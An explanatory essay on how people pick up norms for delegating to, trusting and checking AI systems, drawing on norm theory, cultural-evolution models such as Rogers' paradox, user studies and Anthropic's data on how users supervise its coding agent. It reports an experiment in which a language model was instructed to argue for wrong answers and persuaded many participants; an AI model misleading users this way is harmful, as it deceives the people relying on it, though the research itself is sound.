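# Cultural transmission of norms for using, trusting and checking AI systems

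## What are norms for using, trusting and checking AI, and how do people pick them up?

Norms for using, trusting and checking AI are a group's shared practices for deciding which work to give an AI system, how far to rely on its output, and when to check that output before using it. They apply to work with chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). Laws and company policies cover some of these decisions, and people learn much of the rest from one another. Anthropologists and evolutionary theorists have built mathematical models of this kind of learning since the 1980s, mostly to study older parts of culture, such as languages, tools and folk tales.

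For example, a woman might join a firm that sells office equipment and be given an AI assistant that drafts letters, but no training in using it. She notices that her colleagues send its appointment reminders without reading them but check its price quotations. The man at the next desk compares every figure with the price list before sending one. In her second week, she sends a quotation unread and a customer rings about a wrong discount. After her neighbour jokes about it in front of the others, she stops sending quotations unread.

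### Habit, convention, social norm and written rule

Suppose she also prints every long letter before reading it, because she misses mistakes on a screen. That is a private habit, because she would do it even if everyone else read on screen. The philosopher Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, gives the example of tooth-brushing, which people do whether or not they expect others to. Even something everyone does can be a habit of this kind. Everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter, but not because their neighbours do.

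A convention works only if other people follow it too. The staff start the file name of every AI draft with the same two letters. Any other mark would work as well if everyone used it. Nobody reproaches a person who forgets, but colleagues can't find the file. Sending the reminders unread follows a closely related kind of norm, which Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm. The new employee does it because the others do and presumably know what they are doing, but nobody would mind if she read the reminders. Bicchieri's own example is a young employee who imitates the way experienced colleagues handle complaints. Such imitation saves effort, but everybody may end up relying on the choice of whoever went first.

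Checking the quotations is a social norm because it takes time, each person would sometimes like to skip it, and the others disapprove of anyone who does. The employer also has a written rule that forbids staff to enter customers' bank details into the assistant, with a formal warning for those who break it. Unlike a social norm, a written rule exists whether or not anyone obeys it, just as laws against bribery can coexist with widespread bribery.

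Bicchieri defines a social norm in the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, in terms of a rule R (compare the figures before sending), a type of situation S (sending a quotation) and a population P (the staff). R is a social norm in P if enough people in P know that R exists and applies in S, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. They must believe that enough others follow R (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people conform only if they also believe that their colleagues may reward or punish them. Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist in a group that is not following it, if people know the rule and would follow it but doubt that the others will.

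Norms of this kind apply when people's interests partly conflict. Suppose the new employee and a colleague each prepare half of a large quotation with the assistant, and each can check their own half or skip the check. The payoffs below are Bicchieri's figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which each player does best by letting the other do the work. The employee's payoff comes first in each cell.

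| | Colleague checks | Colleague skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Employee skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever her colleague does, she gains one point by skipping the check. Her colleague faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by checking. A norm changes their preferences. Someone who follows it most prefers that both check, then that both skip, then that she alone skips, and last that she alone checks. Both checking and both skipping are now stable, because neither person gains by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to her, in that order, and let *p* be her estimate of the chance that her colleague checks. The expected value of checking is then 3*p* and that of skipping is *p*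 + 2(1 − *p*), so she checks if *p* is above one half. Once she sees her colleague skip, *p* falls, and she may well stop checking too. Bicchieri points to laboratory experiments in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply as soon as some players defect.

Colleagues seldom see each other check an AI's output, so they infer from the results whether others check. Bicchieri notes that people make such inferences about private conduct in general, and get them wrong when the results have some other cause. For example, a run of correct price quotes may mean that everybody checks the assistant's work or that the assistant rarely gets a price wrong.

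The office is invented, but workers have described elements of it in interviews. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between December 2024 and January 2025. They worked in jobs from law to marketing, and all used generative AI at work at least once a week. An accountant said she still had to confirm an AI answer with a senior or a colleague. A social media manager advised newcomers not to rely on the tools while developing their own creative skills. A bid writer teased colleagues who passed on unedited AI text, a mild, informal sanction of the kind Bicchieri describes. The study recruited individuals rather than whole offices, so only one person describes what each set of colleagues expects.

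Surveys reach more people but in less detail. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), by the American human-resources association SHRM, 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals report pressure to use AI. *The AI Habits Your Coworkers Secretly Hate Most* (Uzialko, 2026), a survey of 1,050 workers for a commercial website, found that 62% were very annoyed by colleagues who use AI-generated work without checking it. But annoyance is a personal opinion, and a social norm also requires people to believe that their colleagues share that opinion and act on it. The percentage of annoyed workers does not measure that belief.

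### Delegation, checking and trust

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI system. Checking, which some researchers call monitoring or verification, means spending effort to find out whether the system's output or action is right. It can take time, money or skill. The new employee can check a price in seconds, but checking a legal citation requires a database and the training to understand its contents.

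Trust here means relying on a system while checking it less often. If the employee at first checked the figures in every quotation and now checks them in one out of ten, she trusts the assistant more than she did, even if she would say otherwise.

This meaning is practical because a colleague can imitate a rate of checking but not a feeling. Employers can also count checks, and game theorists can model each check as reducing the checker's payoff. The definition also keeps trust separate from delegation. Someone who has the assistant write every letter and then reads each one delegates a great deal while trusting it very little.

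Organisational psychologists often define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. This definition includes what a person stands to lose and whether she accepts the risk, neither of which is captured by how often she checks. If two employees each check one draft in ten, but one sends lunch invitations and the other sends contracts, the second takes a much larger risk. People may also check less because they are short of time. A clerk with forty letters to send by noon may skip the checks even though he suspects that several letters are wrong. He would count as trusting the assistant if trust were measured by reduced checking, but not under the psychologists' definition, because he is vulnerable without being willing. A drop in checking can therefore mean either that people have come to rely on the system or only that they have run out of time.

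### Learning alone and learning from others

Individual learning means finding out what works through one's own trials. A data analyst told Xia and colleagues that she was at first sure ChatGPT's answers were right, partly because they came back so quickly, but found they were not when she tried them. Social learning means learning from what other people do, say or make, by observing, copying or being taught. Researchers call it cultural transmission when practices and beliefs spread through a population this way. People can easily combine the two kinds of learning. A software architect in the same study preferred trial and error but conceded that working alone left gaps. The idea of using Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to test units of his code came up in a weekly meeting, and he then explored it himself.

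People do not copy at random. The literature calls their leanings transmission biases, with "bias" in the statistical sense and no reproach intended.

- **Payoff bias** favours those who do well. A junior analyst takes over the prompts and the checking routine of whoever's reports come back with the fewest corrections.
- **Prestige bias** favours those whom others respect, even where the respect has little to do with the practice in question. A manager lets an AI agent run unattended because a famous founder claims to do so.
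- **Conformist bias** favours the majority out of proportion to its size. If seven programmers in a team of ten accept the assistant's code unread, a newcomer who copied one of them at random would do the same with a probability of 70%. For a conformist newcomer the probability is higher.
- **Content bias** favours some practices or stories for what they contain. A tale about a lawyer whose chatbot invented court cases is alarming and easy to retell, and so likely to travel further than advice to look up one citation in ten.

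*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) adds the learner's state to such cues. People may copy because they are unsure, or because finding out for themselves would take too much time or effort. Both conditions are common with AI output, which can look plausible but be wrong. The mix of biases in a population also affects how fast a new practice spreads.

Transmission also differs by whom people learn from. It is vertical when they learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from teachers and other elders, and horizontal when they learn from peers. A child who watches her father ask a voice assistant a question and accept the first answer is learning vertically. The social media manager's advice to newcomers is close to oblique transmission, and the software architect's weekly meeting was horizontal. Horizontal transmission produces faster change than vertical transmission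 because a practice can spread within a single generation.

Few people now in employment grew up watching their parents use chatbots, so transmission from parent to child hardly matters at work so far. Older colleagues have had these tools no longer than anyone else, but they have spent years checking the work of juniors. In the interviews by Xia and colleagues, it is often the seniors who pass on caution. The accountant takes AI answers to them for confirmation, and a trainee solicitor imagines the older generation asking why she does not look in the books. Ideas for new uses tend to come from peers, but staff also pass them up to their managers, as when a human-resources officer urged her supervisor to bring his own bosses round to AI. It is plausible that caution comes mainly from seniors and new uses mainly from peers, but nineteen interviews cannot establish this.

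Norms also govern what a novice should learn, from whom and by what means. In *Coordination in Social Learning*, Mueller argues that norms that coordinate learning in this way were present early in human evolution. The usual account is that norms mattered little at that stage and became important later, mainly to stop people from cheating on joint efforts. Mueller grants that the evolutionary story is partly speculative, but the distinction between coordinating learning and preventing cheating is still useful in an office. An understanding that questions about the assistant go to a particular colleague helps people who already want to learn, whereas the norm of checking quotations pushes people to check when they would rather not bother. Some groups have norms that keep people from discussing AI at all. A professor of digital business told Xia and colleagues that people would think her crazy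 if she brought up generative AI at a coffee morning, and a software engineer said that nobody in his workplace cared how the job got done.

### Machines as sources and as filters

In most of this theory, people copy other people. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution: variation (different practices exist), transmission (people pass them on) and selection (some spread at the expense of others).

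People now copy machines as well as each other. In the game of Go, the quality of professional players' decisions, as rated by an algorithm, barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players adopted some of the program's moves and also began to develop moves unlike either the program's or those of earlier human players. People can learn about a wider range of subjects from chatbots, which reproduce a vast stock of human writing and can be questioned much like a teacher. They can even ask a chatbot about AI itself. The new employee might ask the assistant whether its price quotations need checking, and would then be getting advice on the norm from the system that the norm is meant to control.

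Machines also filter whom and what people get to copy. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, products or people to show a user, did this before chatbots. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research on the social network X, where suggestions of whom to follow disproportionately benefited the users who were already most popular. Ranking by popularity builds something like a prestige or conformist bias into the feed before the reader has chosen whom to copy. The professor of digital business found new directions for her own AI use in LinkedIn posts she had not looked for, so the platform's software in effect chose some of the people she learned from. Platforms tend to promote whatever holds attention, so a striking demonstration of an AI agent should reach more people than a dull account of how someone verified its work. Brinkmann and colleagues do not test this last inference,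 and they present their own list of likely effects as tentative conjectures.

Most research in this area, including *Machine culture*, studies what people learn from AI rather than what they learn from each other about AI, such as which outputs to doubt, whose advice to take, and when a check is worth the trouble. Xia and colleagues reviewed existing frameworks for AI literacy and concluded that they largely overlook the social dynamics of shaming, disclosing and hiding AI use. Hiding makes the subject hard to measure. They cite work in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Hiding also keeps people from learning from each other about AI. One of their interviewees used an AI tool to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and let her believe that the skill was his own. She learned whom to ask next time, but not when such a tool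 gets a formula right or how to tell.

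## What can people learn about an AI system from their own experience?

People who use an AI system every day soon learn what it is useful for, but they learn much less about how often it is wrong. The new employee at the office-equipment firm can tell a clumsy letter from a good one as soon as she reads it, but a wrong discount in a well-written quotation looks just like a right one. She finds the error only if she checks the price list or a customer complains.

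### How many errors does a user see?

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an AI assistant's quotations contain a wrong figure and that the errors fall at random. An employee who checks 50 quotations and catches every error has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of finding none. More than a third of equally careful employees could therefore come away believing that the assistant makes no mistakes.

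Now suppose she checks a fifth of the quotations and spots half the errors in those. She notices an error in 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002 of all quotations, or one in 500. The chance that she notices no errors in 50 quotations is 0.998^50, or about 90%, even though on average one of the 50 is wrong.

The table adds a much worse assistant, which gets 10% of its quotations wrong.

| Chance of noticing no error in 50 uses | 2% of outputs wrong | 10% of outputs wrong |
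|---|---|---|
| **Checks everything, catches every error** | 36% | 0.5% |
| **Checks a fifth, spots half the errors** | 90% | 61% |

The careful employee is about 70 times as likely to see a clean run with the good assistant as with the bad one, so a clean run is strong evidence that her assistant is the good one. The light checker is only one and a half times as likely to see one, and could use either assistant for weeks and come away with the same impression.

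If she stops checking altogether, her only evidence is what other people tell her. Customers will probably complain when a price is too high but not when it is too low, so she will get a lopsided picture of the errors.

In some experiments, people have spotted fewer than half of an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode wrong advice on 9.7% of all trials, or about 39% of the trials on which the advice was wrong. They also overrode about 28% of the correct advice, so some of the successful overrides were probably luck.

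### What feedback changes

If people rely on AI too much because they don't see its errors, showing them the errors should help. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model told to argue for a given answer, whether right or wrong. The first four conversations established the advisor's track record, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still followed its advice.

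The third experiment randomly assigned psychology students to an assistant that was either right in their first four conversations or wrong in all four. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of students it persuaded.

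| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Right four times** | 67% | 38% |
| **Wrong four times** | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students largely stopped following the assistant that had misled them. Without it, the assistant's record made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%). But feedback also made students who had used a reliable assistant easier to mislead when it was finally wrong.

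The students without feedback still caught some of the assistant's errors. During the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet they did not become warier of the assistant as it kept making false claims. Users can reject a bad answer without lowering their opinion of the system, especially if nobody confirms that the answer was bad.

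People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin warily and gain trust as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, which recruited American adults and gave everyone feedback, participants deferred to the language model in 83% of first-conversation disagreements, against 50% for human advisors. After the model had given four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which was not a significant rise. A later comparison, which balanced true and false claims, did find a rise, from 74% to 90%, so a good record may add some trust, but most of the trust was there before the assistant had any record.

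Unlike these advisors, an ordinary chatbot is not usually instructed to defend a falsehood, so its mistakes may be easier to spot. It is also right far more often, so five conversations might contain no mistakes to learn from. Without feedback, the students failed to act on the record even of an assistant that was wrong every time, which should be the easiest kind to recognise.

Feedback doesn't always change what people say they believe about an AI's accuracy. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions about grammar, travel plans and pictures. Each time, they learned whether the AI had been correct, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases.

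The researchers compared the ratings with a standard statistical rule for learning from successes and failures. If a person starts with an estimate p and holds it as firmly as if it rested on S earlier observations, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones the new estimate should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

Someone who starts at 80% with S equal to 10 should raise her estimate to 9/11, about 82%, after one correct answer, or lower it to 8/11, about 73%, after one wrong answer. People can easily leave a two-point rise off a slider, so Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged rating does not prove that nobody learned anything. They also found that people changed their ratings more often when the result was further from what they expected, and a mostly reliable assistant produces few such results.

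The kind of help people get also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that written explanations helped people both to follow correct AI answers and to reject wrong ones on questions from the American law-school admission test. In another of its experiments, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. An employer who only asked staff how confident they felt would therefore not be able to tell which explanations had helped.

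### Giving up early and trusting early

Some people see an error early on and stop using the system. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls the underlying problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People who have a good first experience with a poor option keep using it and soon discover that it is poor, but those who have a bad first experience with a good option drop it and never discover that it is good. This kind of learning therefore works against options that are new or whose results vary a lot, and AI tools are often both.

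People can come to underestimate something even if they don't give up on it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, imagines a learner who twice tries something whose payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If her average so far is positive, she tries it ten more times, and if it is negative, she tries it only once more. She then averages all her payoffs, weighting every result equally. Across many such learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of the estimates are below zero.

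The reason is that a good start gets diluted more than a bad one. If her first two trials average +1, they sum to 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so she ends at 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, she adds only one more trial and ends at −2/3. In general, if she makes k first trials, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected error is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)],

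where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias grows with σ and fades as trials accumulate. Even ideal statistical reasoners do not escape it entirely. Their beliefs are right on average, but in the standard case with bell-shaped distributions most of them still end up too pessimistic.

Denrell's learner studies something that stays the same, but companies replace AI models every few months. An accountant who asked a chatbot a tax question in 2023, got a nonsensical answer and went back to her books is still judging it by that answer. The product has changed several times since then, but she won't learn that it has improved unless she tries it again or somebody tells her.

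*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study by Apple researchers, found that unhelpful answers led users to delay or reduce their next requests. Over a longer period, users also changed the scope and wording of their requests so that more of them worked. This adjustment is sensible, but someone who has learned to ask only for what the assistant can do today may be slow to notice when it can do more.

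In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants watched an AI tool try to produce diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower the bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, so there was little sign that participants drew conclusions from which kinds of task the tool failed on.

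Denrell and March point out that slower or more forgetful learners suffer less from the hot stove effect, because they give a disappointing option more chances. They also stay longer with options that really are bad.

By the same mathematics, the error reverses if the learner gathers more evidence after bad results than after good ones. With one further trial after a good start and ten after a bad one, her estimate is 0.141 too high on average. A person who checks AI output behaves much like this, because each check is a trial and a run of good results gives her reason to check less.

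Suppose that many employees each check their first 20 quotations thoroughly, and that 2% of quotations are wrong, as before. About 67% of the employees find no error. They conclude that the assistant is safe and cut back to checking one quotation in ten, and they spot only half of the errors in the quotations they check. They therefore notice an error about once in 1,000 quotations. The other 33% find at least one error in their first 20, so they put the error rate at 5% or more and go on checking everything, which brings their estimate down towards the true 2%. Both groups used the same assistant and differed only in the luck of their first 20 quotations, but most of the employees are left overestimating its reliability.

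Both kinds of mistake can easily occur in the same office. One worker might give up on the assistant after one bad letter, while another stops checking its work after 20 good quotations. Neither is then collecting the evidence that would change their mind.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Experiments last an hour or so, but habits of supervision may take months to form. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers a longer period. It draws on millions of interactions with Anthropic's systems in late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the data came from other companies' products built on Claude, where Anthropic could see only individual actions. The rest came from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, where it could link a user's sessions and compare new users with experienced ones.

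Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless she changes the setting. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approve, in which the agent acts without asking. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Both sets of figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

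The first change looks like growing trust, as defined here, and the second looks like declining trust. Anthropic interprets them together as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for software because a programmer can run and test the finished code, which may reveal more than approving small edits one by one. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so at least some of these people were following the work closely.

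The figures could also reflect complacency. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and nobody knows how many of those turns contained an error that someone checking each step would have caught. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* noted from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but the rise was four turns in a hundred, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Distinguishing better supervision from complacency would require counting the errors users missed.

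Better models could explain part of the change. An account reaches its 750th session later than its 10th, so it is often using a newer model by then. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, checking it less may be reasonable. But Anthropic observes that its longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without a jump at each new model. This suggests that capability was not the only cause, though it covers only the longest one turn in a thousand and is weak evidence about how ordinary users came to switch on auto-approve.

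The most experienced users on the curve may also differ from the least experienced. Anthropic sorted sessions by the experience of the account and did not report following a fixed group of users. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February averaged about five a day, which is heavy use. Suppose 200 of 1,000 newcomers always auto-approve, the other 800 never do, and nobody changes. If 80 of the first group and 120 of the second reach 750 sessions, the auto-approve share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone learning anything.

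Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approving each step. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it sells the agent, and it concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The best-supported finding is that experienced users supervise differently from new ones. It remains unclear whether they supervise better and how much of the difference they learned from their own trials.

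### Knowing the subject

Knowing the work an AI tool does is different from using the tool often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined this knowledge of the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce and caught the case it got wrong.

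Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In the study, a session counted as a verified success if it appeared to achieve its aim and left hard evidence of doing so, such as passing tests. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers.

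When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Abandoning a session doesn't mean abandoning the product, but the hot stove effect would begin this way, and novices are the least able to tell whether the tool or their request was at fault. The experts' troubled sessions also tended to involve more valuable and probably harder work, so the comparison may understate their advantage.

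The link between expertise and success is partly built into the measurements. Claude judged expertise by how precisely people gave directions, who corrected whom, and what they asked it to verify. Someone who asks for tests therefore looks more expert and also produces more of the evidence required for a session to count as a verified success. Novices also did worse on a looser measure, reaching at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for the other groups. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, month and estimated value, but this cannot rule out other differences between the users.

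If the result holds, it helps explain why people learn different amounts from the same amount of practice. The accountant can check a bookkeeping script against rules she already knows, so she learns something about the agent from each session. A beginner who accepts the same script learns only that it ran. Anthropic notes in its February study that checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Most people who ask a chatbot about a contract or a rash cannot check the answer themselves.

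People can still learn from each other's checks. Suppose that ten employees at the office-equipment firm each send 50 quotations, check a fifth of them and spot half the errors, as in the first example. Each has a 90% chance of noticing no errors. If they tell each other about every error they find, the chance that they all hear of none is about 37% (0.998^500), almost the same as for one employee who catches every error.

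## Does copying other people make a population better at using AI?

Copying improves a population's use of AI only if some people keep testing for themselves and the rest can recognise bad advice and drop it. Employees who tell each other about every error are sharing evidence, but people who copy often see only what others do. A newcomer might see a colleague send the assistant's reminders without reading them, but not how many he read before he stopped, or which version of the assistant he had then.

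### Why cheap copying may not help

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) built a simple model in which a population that can copy does no better than one that can't, even if copying saves its members the effort of finding things out alone. The animals in the model live in a world with two possible states and have two behaviours, each suited to one state. The right behaviour adds b to an animal's basic fitness w (its success in surviving and reproducing), and the wrong one subtracts b. In each generation something disturbs the world with probability u, after which either state is equally likely.

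Some animals learn individually. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a share c of the benefit b, so their fitness is w + b(1 − c) whatever the others do. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort in the simplest version of the model.

What a copier gains depends on the age of the information. Let p be the share of animals that copy. With probability 1 − p, the animal it copies found the behaviour first-hand, one generation ago. With probability p(1 − p), that animal had itself copied one that found it first-hand, two generations ago, and so on back. Information that is τ generations old is still worth b if nothing has disturbed the world since, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. Otherwise it is no better than a guess and adds nothing on average. Summing over all possible ages gives a copier's expected fitness:

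w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)].

Rogers drew his graph with w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8, so learning carries a large fitness penalty and the world changes fast. The table shows the results of his formulas for those values.

| Share that copies | Copier's fitness | Individual learner's fitness | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost none** | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| **25%** | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
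| **56%** | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| **75%** | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| **Almost all** | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A rare copier does well because nearly every animal it might copy has just learned about the world for itself. Copiers therefore leave more offspring, and copying spreads. But each new copier means one fewer animal gathering fresh information, so the information being copied gets older. When about three in ten animals copy, average fitness is slightly above its starting value of 1.10, but copiers still do better than learners, so copying keeps spreading. By the time 56% copy, copiers have lost their advantage and average fitness is back at 1.10.

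This result is known as Rogers' paradox, because human culture plainly has helped people live in places where they could not have survived by trial and error. Rogers agreed, and asked which feature missing from his model explains it. He named four candidates, all things the animals in his model don't do: copy the successful more than the unsuccessful, favour useful behaviours, improve what they copy, and choose between copying and learning for themselves according to how good the available information is. People in an office do all four to some extent.

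### An AI that learns from everyone

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, examined what happens when people can also copy an AI system. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Someone who learns alone succeeds with probability 0.66, which a 5% penalty for learning reduces to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. People with the right behaviour survive each step with probability 0.93, compared with 0.85 for everyone else. If everyone learns alone, the population's long-run score for collective understanding is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58.

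When the simulated people could also copy each other for free, the score again settled at about 0.58. The evidence that the scores are equal comes from the simulations, which ran for 200,000 steps. Under the formula printed in the paper, a lone copier would have a 0.583 × 0.99 = 0.577 chance of having the right behaviour. This is lower than the individual learner's 0.627, so by the formula alone copying would never spread.

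Collins and colleagues also added an AI that learns from the whole population at once. At the end of each step, its chance of giving the right answer is set to the share of people who have the right behaviour. There is no penalty for asking it. The score still settled at about 0.58, even when copying other people carried a higher penalty or was less reliable than asking the AI. This AI learns only what people have already found out, and easier access to that knowledge gives each person another reason to stop looking for more.

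One remedy is to withhold the AI whenever a person would have a better chance of success by learning alone. Under this rule, people in the simulation relied on the AI much less, but the long-run score did not change. This is probably because the population was already shifting towards whichever way of learning gave higher scores, so the rule changed the mix of methods but not the point at which they scored the same.

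The score rose when people judged the AI's answer after getting it. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) had proposed this strategy in *Critical Social Learning* as a solution to Rogers' paradox. A critical social learner copies first, looks at the result, and learns alone if copying has failed. If copying succeeds with probability p₁ and individual learning with probability p₂, she ends up with the right behaviour with probability

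1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A 58% chance from copying and a 62.7% chance from learning alone combine to about 84%. The next people to copy then learn from a better-informed population, so the gain builds on itself. The gain was smaller when Collins and colleagues made the world change very fast.

The strategy works this well because the simulated people always know, without any effort, whether copying has failed. Real users often don't know, as the experiments on AI advice showed. If a critical social learner recognised half of her failures, her chance of success would be 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.627, or about 71%. She would still gain from judging the answers, but only about half as much as if she recognised every failure.

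Relying on an AI may also make people worse at learning without it. Collins and colleagues modeled this by multiplying a person's chance of succeeding alone by 0.9 each time that person learned from the AI. After ten uses, the chance falls from 0.627 to about 0.22, and practice cannot restore it in the model. The population of critical social learners then settled at a lower score than it had reached without the loss of skill. When people could also copy other people, which carried a larger penalty than using the AI but did not damage their skills, they gradually used the AI less and the score stayed high. The 10% loss is an assumption and is not based on measurements of real users.

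The results differ for an AI that investigates the world for itself, because it adds knowledge that people don't have. Current systems can do this, for example by running code to see whether it works. In the simulations, an AI that investigated successfully using few resources raised the score substantially, even if people accepted its answers uncritically. An AI whose investigations often went wrong lowered the score unless people judged its answers.

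All of this concerns what people learn about the world from an AI. The simulations have one AI and one right behaviour at any given time, and the simulated people do not explain anything to each other. Collins and colleagues offer the simulations as an aid to intuition and warn against using them as a detailed guide.

### Advice about AI goes out of date

Neither Rogers nor Collins and colleagues modelled how people learn to use AI. Rogers' argument still applies if the right practice changes from time to time and takes effort to find, as is the case for checking AI systems.

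Suppose checking a quotation at the office-equipment firm takes 50 cents' worth of an employee's time and always catches an error, and a wrong quotation costs the firm $20. Checking is worthwhile if the assistant gets more than 2.5% (0.50/20) of its quotations wrong. At a 5% error rate, the staff should check every quotation. If a new version gets only 1% wrong, an unchecked quotation costs 20 cents on average, and an employee who still follows the old advice to check everything wastes 30 cents on each one. If a later update brings the error rate back to 5%, copying a colleague who has stopped checking loses the firm an average of 50 cents per quotation. It takes dozens of careful checks to tell the two versions apart, so each employee would prefer that someone else do them.

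Suppose that finding the right routine after each release takes six hours of testing. The right routine saves ten hours before the next release, and an outdated one saves nothing. An employee who tests therefore saves four hours overall. One who copies saves ten hours if the copied routine is current, so copying saves more time on average if the chance of that is above 40%. People will keep switching from testing to copying until the chance drops to 40%. Copiers then also save four hours on average, and the office gains no more from its assistant than it would if everyone tested alone. If each release has a 30% chance of making the old routine outdated, Rogers' formula shows that this happens when 71% of staff copy.

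One indication of how fast such advice goes out of date is how often a new model takes the lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of language models into a single Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch's figures, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A training course that takes two months to prepare could easily describe a model that is no longer the best available by the first session.

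TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days that November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

Seven weeks is only a rough guide to how long advice lasts in any one office. Most firms don't change supplier whenever another company's model takes the lead, and a higher score on a general index may make no difference to price quotations. A new model can also be worse at some things. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older Claude model for most of his work. That is one user's opinion, but it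 shows why it isn't safe to assume that each release needs less checking than the last.

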